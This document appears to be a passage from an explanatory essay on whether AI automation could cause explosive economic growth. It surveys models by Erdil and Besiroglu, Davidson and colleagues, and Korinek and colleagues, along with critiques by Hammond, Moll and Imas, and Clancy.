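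People can currently build capital, which has an exponent of about 0.3 in the production function, but not workers. Adding the return to research of 0.32 gives 0.62, which is below one, so growth does not explode. If companies can also build AI workers, the combined exponent on capital and labour rises to about one and the sum to 1.32. Doubling the inputs then eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, which is more than enough to double the inputs again. This happens even though ideas still get harder to find in this model and capital and labour each still have diminishing returns. The sum exceeds one as long as the combined exponent is above 0.68, so a fixed resource with a share of 5 percent, which would lower the exponent to about 0.95, would not prevent acceleration.

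Their other calculation needs no technological progress at all. Output depends on capital and on workers, human or digital, and companies invest in both. The economy grows by at least 30 percent a year if the cost of building a digital worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the actual cost of a digital worker is also about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a common estimate of the brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second. A delay of a few years between investing and getting the digital worker lowers growth only slightly.

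The estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, but nobody knows how much computation would be enough to replace an average worker. In the formula, the growth rate is proportional to the cost of a digital worker raised to the power −0.7, so if a digital worker cost ten times as much, growth would be about 6 percent instead of 30. The calculation also assumes that wear is negligible, which is doubtful for computers. If digital workers lasted five years and other capital lost 5 percent of its value a year, growth would be about 15 percent. Computation has become considerably cheaper since 2023, which would raise the estimate.

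Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and found none decisive. The ones they took most seriously include regulation and inputs that people cannot accumulate quickly, such as land and energy. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time, because the incentive to use AI would be very strong and the cost of training it keeps falling. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that regulation would stop the acceleration permanently, but a delay of 10 or 20 years would need much less coordination. A few large economies could cause such a delay by being slow to license robots or approve power stations.

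They found the argument that people will prefer goods made by humans less convincing. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warned against high confidence because no one has been able to test the models on data from such an economy.

### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond objected in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that these results follow almost automatically from the form of the AK model. Growth eventually fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below one, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if it is slightly above one. Because the long-run prediction is so sensitive to the exponent, Hammond considers the model useful as a thought experiment but not as a forecast.

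This is a fair criticism of the plain AK model. It applies less well to Erdil and Besiroglu's version, in which any exponent above 0.68 gives acceleration. Hammond replies that this threshold assumes a return to research of 0.32, which was estimated from human researchers. He expects the return to fall towards zero as companies add AI researchers without limit. But if AI could do everything, a much lower return would be enough. With an exponent of 0.95, it would only have to exceed 0.05.

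Hammond's point about aggregation is harder to answer. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but people tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and a better way to make pizza does not necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. The equation with a single stock of ideas assumes that it does. In newer growth models, part of each increase in research goes into a greater variety of products, so having more researchers does not raise the economy's growth rate. But these models were designed to explain a world in which companies could not manufacture researchers, and no one knows whether they would still hold after full automation.

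He also argues that consumption has diminishing returns. The comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns more cars than he has time to drive. Customers in rich cities also still pay baristas to pour coffee, although machines can do it. A preference for human service would keep part of spending on human work, and that part could not grow much faster than the population.

Hammond accepts Philippon's view that productivity grows by adding similar amounts each year, and expects AI to make those amounts larger. He therefore expects growth to speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then slow again. He finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting long.

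### A million years of acceleration, or a century without any

People who expect acceleration often cite long-run economic history. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu notes that output once took centuries to double and more recently took 20 to 25 years. An equally large change would cut the doubling time to five years or less.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used a feedback loop to explain a million years of faster-than-exponential population growth. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Trammell and Korinek point out that the fully automated economy has the same loop with machines in place of people, because in both cases output creates more of whatever does the work.

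When people in richer countries began to have fewer children, higher output no longer led to more workers, and growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this supports the theory, because the same equation explains both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of the twentieth century. AI workers would restore the feedback loop, because companies could again use output to create more workers, much faster than people can raise children.

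Figures for output before the nineteenth century are poor, but arithmetic shows that growth must have accelerated at some point. If income per person had grown by 2 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, people in 1500 would have lived on about a four-hundredth of the income of 1800, and they would have starved. Growth must have been close to zero for most of history. This does not show that growth accelerated continuously, because a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, caused by new institutions or the use of coal, fits the same arithmetic.

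If Kremer's loop caused the acceleration, an economy that can build AI workers should accelerate again. If a one-time change in institutions caused it, a larger workforce would raise output, but growth would not necessarily keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek's more modest conclusion, that steady growth is a fact about certain countries in a certain period rather than a law of nature, holds under either explanation.

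The past century of steady growth is also some evidence against acceleration, since electrification and the internet brought no lasting rise in growth. But neither could replace workers in general, so we can't tell from this record what happens when a technology can. Extrapolating the earlier acceleration isn't safe either. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

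### Several sectors that accelerate together

Several fields of research might be able to sustain acceleration together even if none can do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which progress in each sector helps research in the others.

A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all the research in both. Better software and better chips each let the same number of chips do more research. If 1 percent more research effort eventually improves software by 0.7 percent and chips by 0.5 percent, neither field could accelerate alone, because both figures are below one. But effort rises by the sum of the two gains, 1.2 percent, which is more than the 1 percent that started the process. The condition for joint acceleration is

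r(software) + r(chips) > 1

If AI does only part of the research in a field, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, that field's return to research is multiplied by the automated share. Chips have an unusually high return, about 5.2 by the estimate given earlier, so automating 5 percent of chip research contributes 0.26. Adding fully automated software research, with a return of 0.8, brings the sum to 1.06, which is just enough for growth to accelerate.

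Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns in each sector. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

In the calibration reported in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. Automating 8 percent of tasks would double steady growth, and automating 13 percent would be enough to make it explosive.

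Those thresholds are surprisingly low mainly because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so no task is ever a strict bottleneck. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries without such an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but then the forecast depends on the speed of automation, which is the point in dispute. The return to chip research is also an average over four decades. A better chip design has no effect until factories produce it in quantity, and new factories take years to build, so six years would allow only a few rounds of the loop.

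### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept the theory. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an undergraduate textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can easily produce a growth explosion. They also think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

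One recommendation is to first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate this implies.

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Doubling income in 15 years would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten to reach the same level. This exercise helps guard against careless talk about growth rates. Elon Musk's forecast that AI and robots will more than double the world economy in less than ten years, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026), sounds more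 extreme than the 10 to 15 percent a year that Dario Amodei has suggested, but it requires only a little over 7 percent. The exercise cannot show that a tenfold rise is impossible, because it only brings out what people already expect.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. One is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. This is probably the hardest to satisfy within 15 years, because most firms use little AI so far and much work is physical.

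People must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they shift their spending to messy work that is hard to automate, services where they value human contact, or scarce physical inputs, the fast-growing part of the economy shrinks as a share of the total, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Double-digit growth also requires buyers for the output and firms to invest in producing it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's worry that the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. In the standard models, this cannot stop long-run growth, because every sale is income to somebody, and the owners of machines can spend or reinvest that income. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about savers, the saving rate does not fall fast enough to prevent acceleration. The worry is more serious over a few years, since companies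 may put off building factories when they see their customers losing jobs.

The growth models leave out economic losses from cyber incidents caused by AI, so nothing in them corresponds to the assumption that AI causes no such incidents.

The remaining assumption, that AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively, seems less necessary than the others. Erdil and Besiroglu get economic growth of 30 percent with constant technology if digital workers are cheap enough, although someone would first have to develop them. Explosive growth in technology matters more for keeping economic growth high than for reaching 10 percent in a single year.

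If each of the five necessary assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the probability that all five hold would be only 17 percent. They are not independent, however, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate much of research as well. The true probability could therefore be considerably higher.

Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, or get carried away by wishful thinking and elegant mathematics. That may well explain why they believe the forecast, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is right.

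### Anthropic's scenarios and the case for faster growth

The three scenarios for the American economy mentioned earlier come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's economics team published in September 2026. The paper attaches no probabilities to them. Each scenario follows from assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task.

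| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the substantial scenario. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and put their median expectations into the model, the resulting GDP path was also close to that scenario.

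Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the extreme scenario at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to the Financial Express article *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, this scenario implies a US economy of $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario. Clark conceded that the higher figure sounded far-fetched.

The 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario comes almost entirely from machines taking over a large share of office work within about four years, and it does not mark the start of a singularity. After that, growth would fall back unless machines took over physical work too. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent higher than without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back. The model cannot produce a growth explosion because it has no rapid progress in robotics and omits important feedback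 between research and automation. Anton Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the six-year singularity, and the two results differ because the models contain different feedback loops.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* predicts faster growth, which may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks and passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. The model produces this growth even with bottlenecks, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. The result depends on automation spreading through a large part of the economy within a few years, and on companies building the hardware that this requires.

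The economist Matt Clancy doubts that growth models remain reliable at such high growth rates. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, he calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years' worth of progress, comparable to going from covered wagons to rockets. Economists simplify their models in ways that do little harm near 2 percent growth, but nobody has checked whether those simplifications are also harmless at 20 percent.

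GDP may also become a poor guide to how much an economy has changed. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can predict little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth once new kinds of goods appear. An economy could change radically without the official growth rate reaching any particular level.

Some of the people in this dispute have bet on that official rate. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The three win if real US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They break even on average if the chance of that is 20 percent, but they need a somewhat higher chance if they expect money to matter less to them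 in so rich an economy.
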